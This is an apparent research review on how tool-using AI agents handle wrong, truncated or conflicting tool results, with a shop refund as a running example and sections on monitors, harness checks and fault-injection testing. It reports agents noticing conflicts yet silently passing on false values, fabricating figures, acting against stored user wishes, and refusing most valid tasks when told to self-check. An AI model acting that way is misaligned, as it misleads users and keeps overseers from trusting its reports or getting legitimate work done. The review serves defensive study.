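Agents sometimes notice a conflict and still report the false result. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of six models in runs that ended with the false answer. In the code test, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 73 and 64 percent. The two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4 and 14 percent, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such remarks out.

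Only 4.2 percent of the final answers that adopted false search or code results warned the user. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63 percent of its available reasoning summaries for the search test, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

Other experiments confirm that a model can judge a result correctly and then disregard its own judgment. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems. Separately, they asked the models to solve the same problems and gave them the proposed solutions as outside evidence. When solving the problems, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the incorrect solutions they had rejected when checking. The older calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggested this, though it used much weaker models.

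In the shop, even a wrong refund of $80 would do less harm if the agent also reported that the payment record shows $72, because staff could then correct the refund the same day.

### Tools are usually right

One reply to these results is that an agent should defer to its tools, because tools are usually right and the model's memory is often wrong. Tests by Yang and colleagues partly support this. The models answered 54.7 percent of the search questions correctly from memory, while six of them averaged 94.2 percent when the search results were correct. If a search tool is right 95 percent of the time, an agent that always believes it will answer at least about 89 percent correctly, so always trusting the tool is better than always trusting the model.

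A tool that is usually right can be less reliable when the model disagrees with it. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, an early paper on the problem, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models to answer each question once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's answers with tools were right for about 81 percent of all questions. When its two answers conflicted, the tool answer was right 51 percent of the time, the memory answer 19 percent, and neither 30 percent. With Qwen-2.5 72B, memory was right in 43 percent of the conflicts and the tools in 31 percent. These models are old, and some of the errors came from using the tools badly, but as in the calculation for tools A and B, errors were concentrated among the disagreements.

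Deferring to tools also becomes harder to justify as models improve. If models simply copy what a tool returns, a tool that is right 80 percent of the time helps a model that would otherwise be right 55 percent of the time, but harms one that would be right 90 percent of the time. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence improved the results of weaker models and worsened those of stronger ones. Better models will therefore gain reliability from their own knowledge only if they also learn when to use it instead of the tool's output.

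An adoption rate cannot show whether an agent has learned this, because an agent that ignored every tool would score perfectly. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that controls which source is right. Each model first answered 542 factual questions without tools, then received a tool result that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. This produces four cases, and a model that always favors the same source cannot succeed in all of them. The last column gives the range for four small instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

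| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | Sound response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the shared answer | |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer | Kept it in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Report the conflict and give neither answer | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% |

The sum of the second and third rows shows whether an agent defers to the tool selectively. If an agent always picks one of the two answers and follows the tool with probability q, regardless of which answer is right, it will follow a correct tool in a share q of cases and keep its own correct answer in a share 1 − q. The rates then add up to 100 percent whatever q is. An agent that can tell which answer is right should score above 100, up to a maximum of 200. Llama-3.1-8B scored 110, and the other three models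 scored between 95 and 98. Scores below 100 are possible because a model can also give neither answer. These models followed correct tools because they deferred in nearly all cases, whether or not the tool was right.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 117 by the same sum. It was better at both following correct tools (96 percent) and keeping its own correct answers in conflicts, though it kept only 21 percent of them. It also declined to answer after a tool error only 44 percent of the time, compared with 74 to 99 percent for the smaller models. Stopping after a tool error and resisting a wrong value are evidently separate skills, so a team needs to measure both.

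*MemToC* covers no proprietary models. It also required models to give a best guess without tools, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky, and a model has little basis for keeping a lucky guess when a tool contradicts it. The result on disclosure does not depend on whether those answers were lucky. Two people read 120 responses in which a model had followed a tool's wrong answer, and found none that acknowledged the disagreement.

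Yang and colleagues report a similar pair of measures for agents that choose their own searches: accuracy when the search results are correct, and how often the agents adopt false results. The six models they tested scored 94.2 percent with correct results and adopted 75.4 percent of the false ones. An ideal agent would maintain that accuracy while adopting almost no false results. The number of warnings should be reported alongside both measures.

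### A record contradicts the user

When a customer and a database disagree, which one an agent should believe depends on what the claim is about. The payment record is better evidence of what the customer paid than the customer's memory. But if the shipping record lists a lamp as "in transit" and the customer has sent a photograph of it broken, the record is probably out of date.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for agents to follow when sources disagree. Before acting, the agent must have seen evidence for each assumption behind the action, confirmed the assumption with the user, or disclosed its doubt while the action can still be undone.

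They then tested how agents respond when a tool contradicts the user. In one set of tasks, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Among 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true, agents deleted the folder, or took the equivalent step in similar tasks, in 28 percent of runs. Agents did so in 67 percent of runs when the user said nothing about the contents. The false claim made agents more careful, apparently because it gave them something to check.

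The effect reversed when the claim concerned a different record. A user asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search showed one reservation but reported that two matched. Across 18 models, agents cancelled the one they could see in 65 percent of runs. This rose to 78 percent if the user added that there was only one reservation, even though the search had just reported two. When the search listed both reservations, agents went ahead in only 24 percent of runs without the user's claim and 33 percent with it. These agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were about to change but accepted claims about other records without checking.

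Handling disagreement between sources is one of the clearest improvements in newer models. When the search reported a second reservation, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened it and never cancelled either reservation without asking. They also never acted on a false claim that something was empty. Their caution depended on a visible sign of the conflict. When the search returned one reservation with no hint of another, they cancelled it in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

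Such hidden conflicts occur in ordinary tools. The customer lookup in *τ-bench* returns the first customer whose name and postcode match, without mentioning any others. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 of the benchmark's retail tasks. When the lookup returned the wrong person, 13 earlier models changed that person's orders or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. More capable models can resolve contradictions in the data they receive, but this lookup doesn't give them the second customer's record.

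Users can also contradict a source and insist that they are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a source described as reliable contradicted the user in a single prompt, models sided with the source more often than with the user. Some models are less likely to resist the user over several turns. In a task from *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a contact list gave two phone numbers and marked one "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 first rejected the marked number, then used it after the simulated user insisted.

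*KC-Bench* tested nine models on 238 tasks covering three kinds of conflict. In the retail tasks, the customer gives an email address that belongs to an account in somebody else's name, and the agent has to question this before it reveals or changes anything. Success ranged from 12 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 73 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the personal-assistant tasks, an expired record conflicts with a current one. In the third kind, the user makes a false claim, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for an import tariff based on it.

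No model did well on all three kinds of conflict. Gemini 3 Flash handled 80 percent of the conflicts between old and new records but only 7 percent of the users' false statements. An agent's skill with one kind of conflict was thus a poor guide to its skill with another. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but a gap of 73 points is too large for that.

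### Stored instructions contradict each other

Many agents also use instructions written earlier. A memory system saves notes about a user's preferences and past requests, and developers write skill files with instructions for carrying out procedures. Both enter the model's input as ordinary text, often with nothing to indicate which takes precedence. For example, the shop's memory might contain a note that customer 4417 wants all refunds as store credit, while its skill file requires refunds to always go to the original card.

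The agent's response should depend on the kind of instruction. A stored fact, such as an address, is an old record, so the agent should check it against a current one. On questions of style, the agent can usually follow the user's preference. If one instruction forbids an action that the other requires, the agent should wait and ask, at least if the action is hard to undo. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, defends this last rule by arguing that an agent can recover from a delay but often can't recover from an action.

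Pandey tested three open models on 52 scenarios, each with one contradiction between a memory note and a skill file. In one scenario, the note says that the user deploys software to an old server, and the skill file requires a new one. Over 1,383 runs, Pandey recorded only which source the agent followed and did not count either as correct.

The models did not consistently favor either the user's note or the skill file. When the note forbade an action that the skill file required, GPT-OSS-20B followed the note in 72 percent of runs, while Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill file in 97 percent. For facts and procedures, all three models followed the skill file more often when it was closer to the user's request, although position has no bearing on which instruction should take priority. Each figure is based on at most 39 runs of 13 scenarios, so only the largest differences are reliable.

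Developers can state which source takes priority, and Pandey tested this by adding a sentence saying that skill files take absolute precedence over memory. The two stronger models then followed the skill file in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the kind of conflict. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, still broke the rule in most runs on facts and procedures. For GPT-OSS-20B, the sentence also raised compliance with the skill file from 28 to 90 percent in conflicts over forbidden actions. A developer might write such a rule to settle which server to use, but it also led the agent to delete accounts and migrate databases against the user's stored wishes.

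Users would rarely have learned of the contradiction, because the agent disclosed nothing about it in 89 percent of all runs. It stopped to ask in about 6 percent. The 89 percent figure partly reflects the format, since 98.8 percent of the runs that ended in a tool call contained no text. The runs were also classified by a simple phrase search, which may have missed some disclosures. Still, a customer who had asked for store credit would see only that the money had gone to the card, with no explanation of why the agent hadn't followed the request.

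## Can checks outside the model catch what it misses?

Agents often accept a bad result, and they seldom report a conflict even when they detect one. A team can respond by changing the agent's instructions, training the model, or adding software that checks its work. Researchers have tested all three, and the results help a team choose between improving the model and adding more software around it.

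### Telling the agent to check

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference. The agents detected 60.6 percent of quiet faults without the added sentence and 59.6 percent with it.

Sun and colleagues earlier found that a short warning about unreliable tools did help models catch wrong results. Kraishan's explanation is that those models judged a single result when asked, whereas the agents in the newer study had to notice the problem while carrying out a plan.

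Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, and the share of correct answers barely changed. The instruction helped most when the tool returned a clear error, such as a refused permission, where fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent. It didn't help after partial results, where fabrication went from 38 to 40 percent, because an agent that hasn't detected that half the rows are missing has no sign that the instruction applies.

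Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three instructions: compare results with what you know, verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or disclose conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct search results | False search results adopted | Wrong code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
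| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing worked best against false search results, but it also made agents doubt true ones. Verifying avoided this problem. It helped more with code than with search, probably because a model can redo a calculation, while repeating a search in this test returned the same false answer. Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to search results and told agents to consider the labels. Agents still adopted 70.3 percent of the false results labelled "Low", compared with 74.9 percent of those labelled "High".

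These studies conflict less than they seem to. An instruction can change how an agent responds to a sign of trouble, but only if there is a sign to respond to. A refused permission is one, and so is a sum the model can work out for itself, but a file with half its contents missing gives no such sign.

### Training on faults

Training gave similarly mixed results. Yang and colleagues used several standard methods to train three open models to resist false search results. The largest improvement that kept most of a model's accuracy came from showing Qwen3-30B pairs of responses and rewarding the one that resisted. Its rate of adopting false results fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, and its accuracy when given correct results fell by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful resistance raised its adoption rate from 68.8 to 78.6 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct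 answers raised adoption slightly in two of the three models.

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report far larger gains. They inserted failures into recorded tool-use runs, had GPT-5 write a recovery for each, and trained open models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When the finished system detects an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies its recorded recovery. Gemma-3-12B recovered from 24 percent of failures before these changes and 90 percent after.

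The difference is probably due mainly to the kind of fault. *PALADIN* deals mostly with execution errors such as timeouts, which are easy to detect and have standard remedies. A false search result looks like a true one, so the model has to weigh it against its own memory, and no standard remedy exists.

Much of *PALADIN*'s gain also came from the stored examples. Without them, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61 percent of failures, while a competing method that could consult recovery instructions 70 percent of the time recovered from 76 percent. A harness could supply such advice to an untrained model. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected recoveries. This setup may have favored models trained on GPT-5's own recoveries.

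Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, used reinforcement learning with a wider mix of problems. Some simulated users were vague or changed their minds, and some tools failed, cut results short or returned misleading ones. Part of each batch of practice runs had no faults, and the software added harder faults only once the model did almost as well on runs with faults as on runs without them. After this training, Qwen3-32B succeeded 2 to 7 percentage points more often on six sets of noisy tasks than after the same kind of training without faults. On noisy retail tasks, for instance, its success rate was 43.2 percent, compared with 37.7 percent after fault-free training. The gain is moderate, and the model still failed more than half of the retail tasks.

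Models may already contain information that training has not taught them to use. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to classify a code tool's latest numerical result as right or wrong almost perfectly. Shifting that activity toward the pattern associated with wrong numbers made models adopt fewer false results, though it did little to improve accuracy in two of the three models. This gives some support to the view that better models will solve the problem, at least in arithmetic.

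### Checking the answer with code

A second language model could review an agent's answers for problems the agent overlooked. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor did this by asking a model whether each final answer was fabricated. The model rejected 46 wrong answers but also 39 right ones. It had no more access to the truth than the agent did, so it was mostly judging whether the answer sounded right.

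Such a reviewer does even worse when most answers are correct. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refunds are wrong, and a reviewer judges both right and wrong refunds correctly 90 percent of the time. It will reject 18 wrong refunds and 98 right ones.

The later monitor leaves most of the checking to ordinary code, which compares the answer with what the tools returned:

1. Code picks out the main values in the answer and searches for them in the tool results. If none of them appears, the agent may have invented them.
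2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This check runs before the monitor rejects anything for a missing value, since a correct total often appears in no single tool result.
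4. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with advice, and the agent can revise it once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. Once an error has appeared during the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections.

| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
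|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without step 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The two Llama models gained most, with the smaller one rising from 19 to 39 percent correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the agents it supervised, so part of the improvement may come from its advice during the task. But the recalculation step misread some tasks that required a further conversion and rejected correct answers, so the results understate how well the monitor could work.

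The monitor did little about truncated data. For the agent that reported $32,000 from half a file, step 3 adds up the same half and gets the same total. The answer addresses the right question, so step 4 passes it too. With the full monitor, fabrication after partial results fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and without step 4 it did not fall at all. The supervising model did not help in most of these runs because it acts only after an error, and a truncated file produces none. To catch the missing rows, the monitor would need information from another source, such as the number of rows the file should have.

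### Rules learned from normal results

Some bad results break rules that good ones follow. The software in *Outcome Monitors* learns such rules from runs in which the tools worked, and keeps a rule only if every example obeyed it. It might learn that a price is always positive, that the order number in a result matches the one in the request, or that two fields always have a fixed relation. When a new result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note, which the agent may ignore, that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try.

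On 80 difficult workflows with quiet faults, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In further experiments, notes without the list of other tools had no measurable effect, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. The agents mainly needed to know what other tools they could use, and a more exact description of the fault made no detectable difference.

For comparison, the researchers had a language model review each tool call before it ran. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be chance, and made the runs about six times as expensive. The notes raised it by 15 points on the same workflows and added 7 percent to the cost.

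In a test with retail tasks, the software had learned a rule that closely matches the refund problem, namely that an order's net payment equals the total price of its items. A rule like this would flag the $80 lamp, because order totals and payments matched until the nightly job stopped copying discounts. But the note brought no measurable benefit. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without it, doing better with the note on nine tasks and worse on nine others. The model already completed most of these tasks despite the fault, and the test was too small to detect a moderate effect. When the fault was an impossible order status, which blocked more tasks, the model completed 6 of 50 without the note and 20 with it.

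Learned rules also catch only the kinds of fault they can express. The software flagged about 46 percent of faults modelled on real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 that changed a structured value, such as a number or a date, but only 6 of 27 that altered the wording of plausible text. On tasks with no fault, stray notes helped five runs succeed and caused five to fail.

### Taking the decision away from the model

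Dip and colleagues use stricter rules, which the harness enforces. Their main check detects when a service ignores part of a query. When the agent requests the number of lamp orders that ended in a refund, the harness also requests the number that did not, without involving the model. If the service works, the two counts must add up to the total. The order service in the earlier example returned 90 for both, out of 90 orders, so it can't have answered the query as sent.

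If a result passes the check, the agent receives it unchanged. If it fails, the harness repeats the query once. If it fails again, the harness removes the number from the result and from then on accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two counts that have not passed, the harness answers that the count cannot be determined. When a result breaks a learned rule, the harness only adds a warning, because learned rules can be wrong.

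The experiments varied the evidence and who acted on it. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong, averaged across seven open models, when the service had a quiet fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Blocked results that a language model distrusted, without the extra queries | 70.8% |
| Passed on that model's opinion, with the extra queries | 71.2% |
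| Blocked results that the model distrusted, with the extra queries | 6.1% |
| Warned the agent that a result had failed the check | 70.1% |
| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld results that failed the check | 1.7% |

Neither blocking without evidence nor evidence that the agent was free to ignore helped much. The warning was much more effective when the agent was also allowed to give no answer, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from zero to 59 percent depending on the model. Allowing no answer without giving a warning changed almost nothing. This supports the explanation for the mixed results of instructions, since the agents needed both a sign of the fault and an acceptable way to respond to it.

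Newer models still needed enforcement. Across GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, withholding cut wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. A warning alone cut Sol's rate from 89.4 to 11.3 percent, but it hardly changed Terra's, and Luna's rose slightly. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent. But accuracy on tasks without any fault also fell, from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models refused to answer most of them. When the harness ran the check, accuracy on those tasks was 98.1 percent.

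Withholding prevents wrong answers mostly by leaving tasks unanswered. When calls had faults, it also cut the open models' correct answers from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. If a quarter of all calls had such faults, an agent with this protection would answer 67 percent of tasks and get 3.3 percent of those answers wrong. Without protection, it would answer 90 percent and get 24.6 percent wrong. Many shops would accept that tradeoff for refunds, though they would need someone to handle the unanswered third.

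The check also misses errors that are consistent with one another. On six kinds of fault the researchers devised after finishing the design, it cut wrong answers only from 61 to 24.5 percent. They also tried a harness that worked out a replacement count another way. On these new faults, it marked 49 wrong replacements as verified, so a harness that can't confirm a repair should leave the value out.

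An outside check that rejects a faulty query can lead to a correct answer when the agent can fix the fault. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine public research databases, using documentation with one misspelled filter name. The databases ignored the unknown filter, and 89.8 percent of answers were wrong. When the harness rejected any filter missing from the database's published list, the agents received a clear error, and correct answers rose from 3.5 percent to about 70 percent.

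### Matching the remedy to the fault

After a check detects a fault, the system still has to choose a response. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that diagnoses each fault and chooses a suitable recovery. It waits and retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed request, and replaces stale data with a fresh copy. If two sources contradict each other, it consults an independent source or asks for clarification. Each recovery uses part of a fixed budget of attempts, time and money, and a verifier checks the outcome. If the budget runs out, the harness returns a limited result, hands the case over or stops.

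In 100 simulated tasks with faults at varying rates, this design completed 98.8 percent of runs, compared with 94.5 percent for plain retries and 93.8 percent for starting again with a new plan. The advantage was larger when the harness had only one attempt at recovery. Targeted recovery then completed 94.0 percent of runs, and retries completed 85.3 percent. When tools returned wrong but plausible values, the version with a verifier passed on none of them, while the versions without one passed on 13 to 18 percent.

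These numbers are weak evidence about real agents because the main experiment used no live language model, and its tools, faults and correct answers all came from the researchers' own templates. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed every task. Turning on the verifier raised success from 96.7 to 100 percent, a difference of one run out of 30. The study does show that when the diagnosis is right, a suitable remedy makes better use of a limited number of attempts. Babu and Agrawal also advise more caution with tools that have irreversible effects, such as purchases.

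### A second opinion helps only if its errors are different

Engineers often guard against faults by using several components and taking a majority vote. If three sources are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in only 0.7 percent of cases. If all three are wrong in the same cases, the vote is still wrong 5 percent of the time.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures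 to common readings of ambiguous specifications and similar approaches to the problem.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 test cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. But if the errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed on less than one of the million cases.

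Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that gap. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

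*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for correlated sources given earlier, three forecasts with that correlation contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

A second model that checks the refund agent by rereading the order record will read the same $80. It might catch a copying error but not an error in the record itself, so the payment record is a much better check. Code is also a good check on a language model, because a program that adds up a column makes different mistakes from a model that reads it.

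### When the payment and shipping records conflict

No study has tested all these remedies together, but the results from separate studies suggest how the shop could design a degraded mode. Suppose the shop takes payment only after the carrier confirms delivery. The payment record for customer 4417 shows $72 taken on 3 March, but the shipping record still lists the order as "in transit". The customer has sent a photograph of a broken lamp, and the policy allows refunds only for goods delivered within the past 30 days.

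Before any refund, the harness reads the records itself and applies three rules:

- The refund must not exceed the payment minus any earlier refunds, so an $80 refund fails.
- The payment record must not already contain a refund for this lamp.
- If the shop has taken payment, the shipping record must say "delivered".

The last rule fails. The harness waits a minute and reads both records again, since one may be late. If they still conflict, it blocks the refund tool for this case, because a warning alone might not stop the agent. It then gives the agent both values and a list of permitted next steps.

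The agent may query the carrier's tracking service, ask the customer when the lamp arrived, and add notes to the case. It may not issue a refund, send a replacement, edit either record, or promise money. The carrier is the best place to look because the shop's shipping record is a copy of the carrier's data. The carrier's answer therefore replaces the shop's copy and does not count as separate evidence.

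| What happens next | Response |
|---|---|
| The carrier confirms delivery on 3 March | The harness repeats its checks with the new status, unblocks the tool and lets the agent refund $72 |
| The carrier also says "in transit" | A member of staff takes over |
| The carrier's service fails twice | A member of staff takes over |
| The payment record already shows a refund | A member of staff takes over at once |
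| The customer asks for a person | A member of staff takes over at once |
| The conflict is still open after an hour | A member of staff takes over |

If the harness can't resolve the conflict, it sends the customer a fixed message and fills in only values it has checked. The message could read: "We have received your report and photograph. You paid $72 for this lamp. Our records disagree about its delivery, so we have not issued a refund yet. A member of staff will check and reply by 5 p.m. tomorrow. You don't need to do anything." A fixed message makes sense because agents rarely disclose conflicts on their own, and a model might add a promise the shop can't keep.

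The staff member receives both records with the time of each reading, the carrier's reply, the photograph and a list of the agent's actions. They can approve the refund, refuse it or ask the customer for more information. An approved refund uses the idempotency key that the harness created for the case, so it can't pay twice. The staff member also notes which record was wrong so the team responsible can fix the cause.

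### What the reviewer can miss

People also accept wrong results that look normal. Research on automation has long documented this pattern in human operators, and Kraishan compares agents' trust in their tools to it. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, "lamp delivered, refund due", is likely to approve it. The shop should show the two records first and the agent's suggestion only after the reviewer has decided.

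The number of refunds sent to a person also matters. If 2 percent of the shop's 20,000 refunds a quarter go to staff and each takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 67 hours on them. If shipping records are often late and the share rises to 10 percent, staff will spend about 333 hours, most of it on refunds that were fine. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to approve refunds without reading them. The second reading and the carrier lookup are therefore useful even when they only remove false alarms.

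A reviewer also sees only the cases that some check has flagged. If the carrier wrongly reported a delivery, the payment and shipping records would reflect the mistake, every rule would pass, and the refund would go out without review. *Outcome Monitors* cites one working system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70 percent of the silent failures. So the shop's staff should also read some of the refunds that passed every check.

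## How can a team test more than the success rate?

The shop's team still has to test whether its safeguards for conflicting records work together. The agent's ordinary success rate isn't enough to judge this, because the records agree in most refunds. The team has to introduce faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection, and measure more than whether the refund was right.

### Building the test

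The team first chooses refund cases where software can check the final state. For the broken lamp, the database must end with one $72 refund to the original card for the right order, and nothing else changed. Kraishan started with 400 candidate tasks, kept the 312 that ran locally, had three to ten user turns and came with a working solution, and then drew 24 of those. Kraishan fixed the list before the first run, which is good practice because a team that can still drop cases may drop the ones its agent fails. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the database, or a refund from one run could turn up in the next.

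The agent then does every task several times with all tools working. In Kraishan's test, two of these runs of the same task ended in the same state 84.4 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 41.7 percent with DeepSeek-V3, so each model needs its own baseline. These runs also show how often the agent raises false alarms, but somebody should read a few of the alarms first because some may be correct. Some of Kraishan's simulated services returned genuine errors during these runs, such as a refused login, and agents were right to report them.

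Next, the team repeats each task with one deliberate fault, recording its type and where it occurs. Software between the agent and the order tool might change $72 to $80 in the first reply without changing the database. If later replies show $72 again, the test measures whether the agent reads the record twice. If they keep showing $80, it measures whether the agent checks another source. The second test is closer to the shop's problem because the nightly job's fault persists. To compare two versions of the agent, the team should give both the same faults, as Babu and Agrawal did for the recovery methods they compared.

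The team must then confirm that the fault took effect, because an agent that doesn't call the affected tool won't encounter it. In Kraishan's test, timeouts took effect in 99 percent of the runs meant to have them, but missing tools did in only 71 percent. The team has to exclude runs where the fault did not take effect, but this can make a careless agent look better than it is. For example, if the fault is in the payment record, the results leave out any run in which the agent skipped that record.

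Finally, the team scores each run on several outcomes.

| Outcome | What counts when the order tool returns $80 |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent questions the total or opens another record to check it |
| Recovery | The database shows one refund of $72 on the right card |
| Fabrication | The final message gives a wrong amount as fact |
| Honest failure | No money moves, and the message says that the agent could not confirm the amount |

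The team should score separately whether the agent notices a problem, because an agent may question the total and still refund $80. The team should also count runs in which the agent stops without saying anything, since they fit none of these outcomes.

A team should also count runs that don't finish for outside reasons, such as a used-up quota. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes a pilot in which three free models used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. This inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent.

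### Faults, rewording and repetition together

A fault rate is hard to interpret without the length of the task. Babu and Agrawal apply their fault rate to every step at which a tool can fail. At a rate of 0.1 per step, with independent faults, a ten-step task has about a 65 percent chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 27 percent for a three-step task.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated attempts, rewording and tool faults in one function, R(k, ε, λ), called the reliability surface. The function gives the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks, at a given level of rewording, ε, and a given level of tool faults, λ. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, and R(k, 0, 0) is pass^k.

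| Axis | What it varies | Levels tested |
|---|---|---|
| k | The number of attempts that must all succeed | 2 |
| ε | The request: synonyms, date formats and the order of conditions at 0.1, plus irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through at 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| λ | The tools: timeouts, rate limits, changed formats, and partial or stale data | 0, 0.2 |

Rewording a request doesn't change the correct final state. A booking for "tomorrow" and one that gives tomorrow's date should leave identical records, so Gupta could check the reworded tasks without writing new answers.

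Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9 percent of the time with the original wording, 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording, and 84.0 percent with both heavy rewording and faults. These numbers come from only 20 tasks and an old model, and Gupta's results for faults are hard to reconcile. Faults lowered success by 7.5 to 10 points in one comparison, but agents passed 96.25 percent of runs in a separate test with mixed faults at the same level. Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each type of fault had only 80 runs, and agents passed 75 with rate limits and 79 with timeouts.

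The surface is more useful for planning tests than as a set of findings. The shop can use it to plan a test that combines a badly worded request with a failing payment service, since customers still write in while tools are failing.

### Longer tasks

Gupta's tasks are short. Khanal and colleagues varied the length, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task in each of two harnesses, without injecting any faults. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks of two hours or more.

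Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because one mistake leads to others. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 percent of the short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would solve 33 percent (0.758^4) of tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2 percent of those in the study's "long" category.

The same calculation for all ten models only partly supports this conclusion. Six models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, which the calculation treats as twice as long as short ones, but only two fell below it on long tasks. DeepSeek V3 solved 84.8 percent of the long tasks, more than the 74.5 percent the formula predicts. The calculation also assumes that long tasks are four times as long as short ones, but they take a person at least six times as long.

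Khanal and colleagues divided each task into weighted parts and gave partial credit. The kind of work affected scores more than how long it would take a person. Between the shortest and longest length categories, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need just four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. A team should therefore measure task length in tool calls as well as human time.

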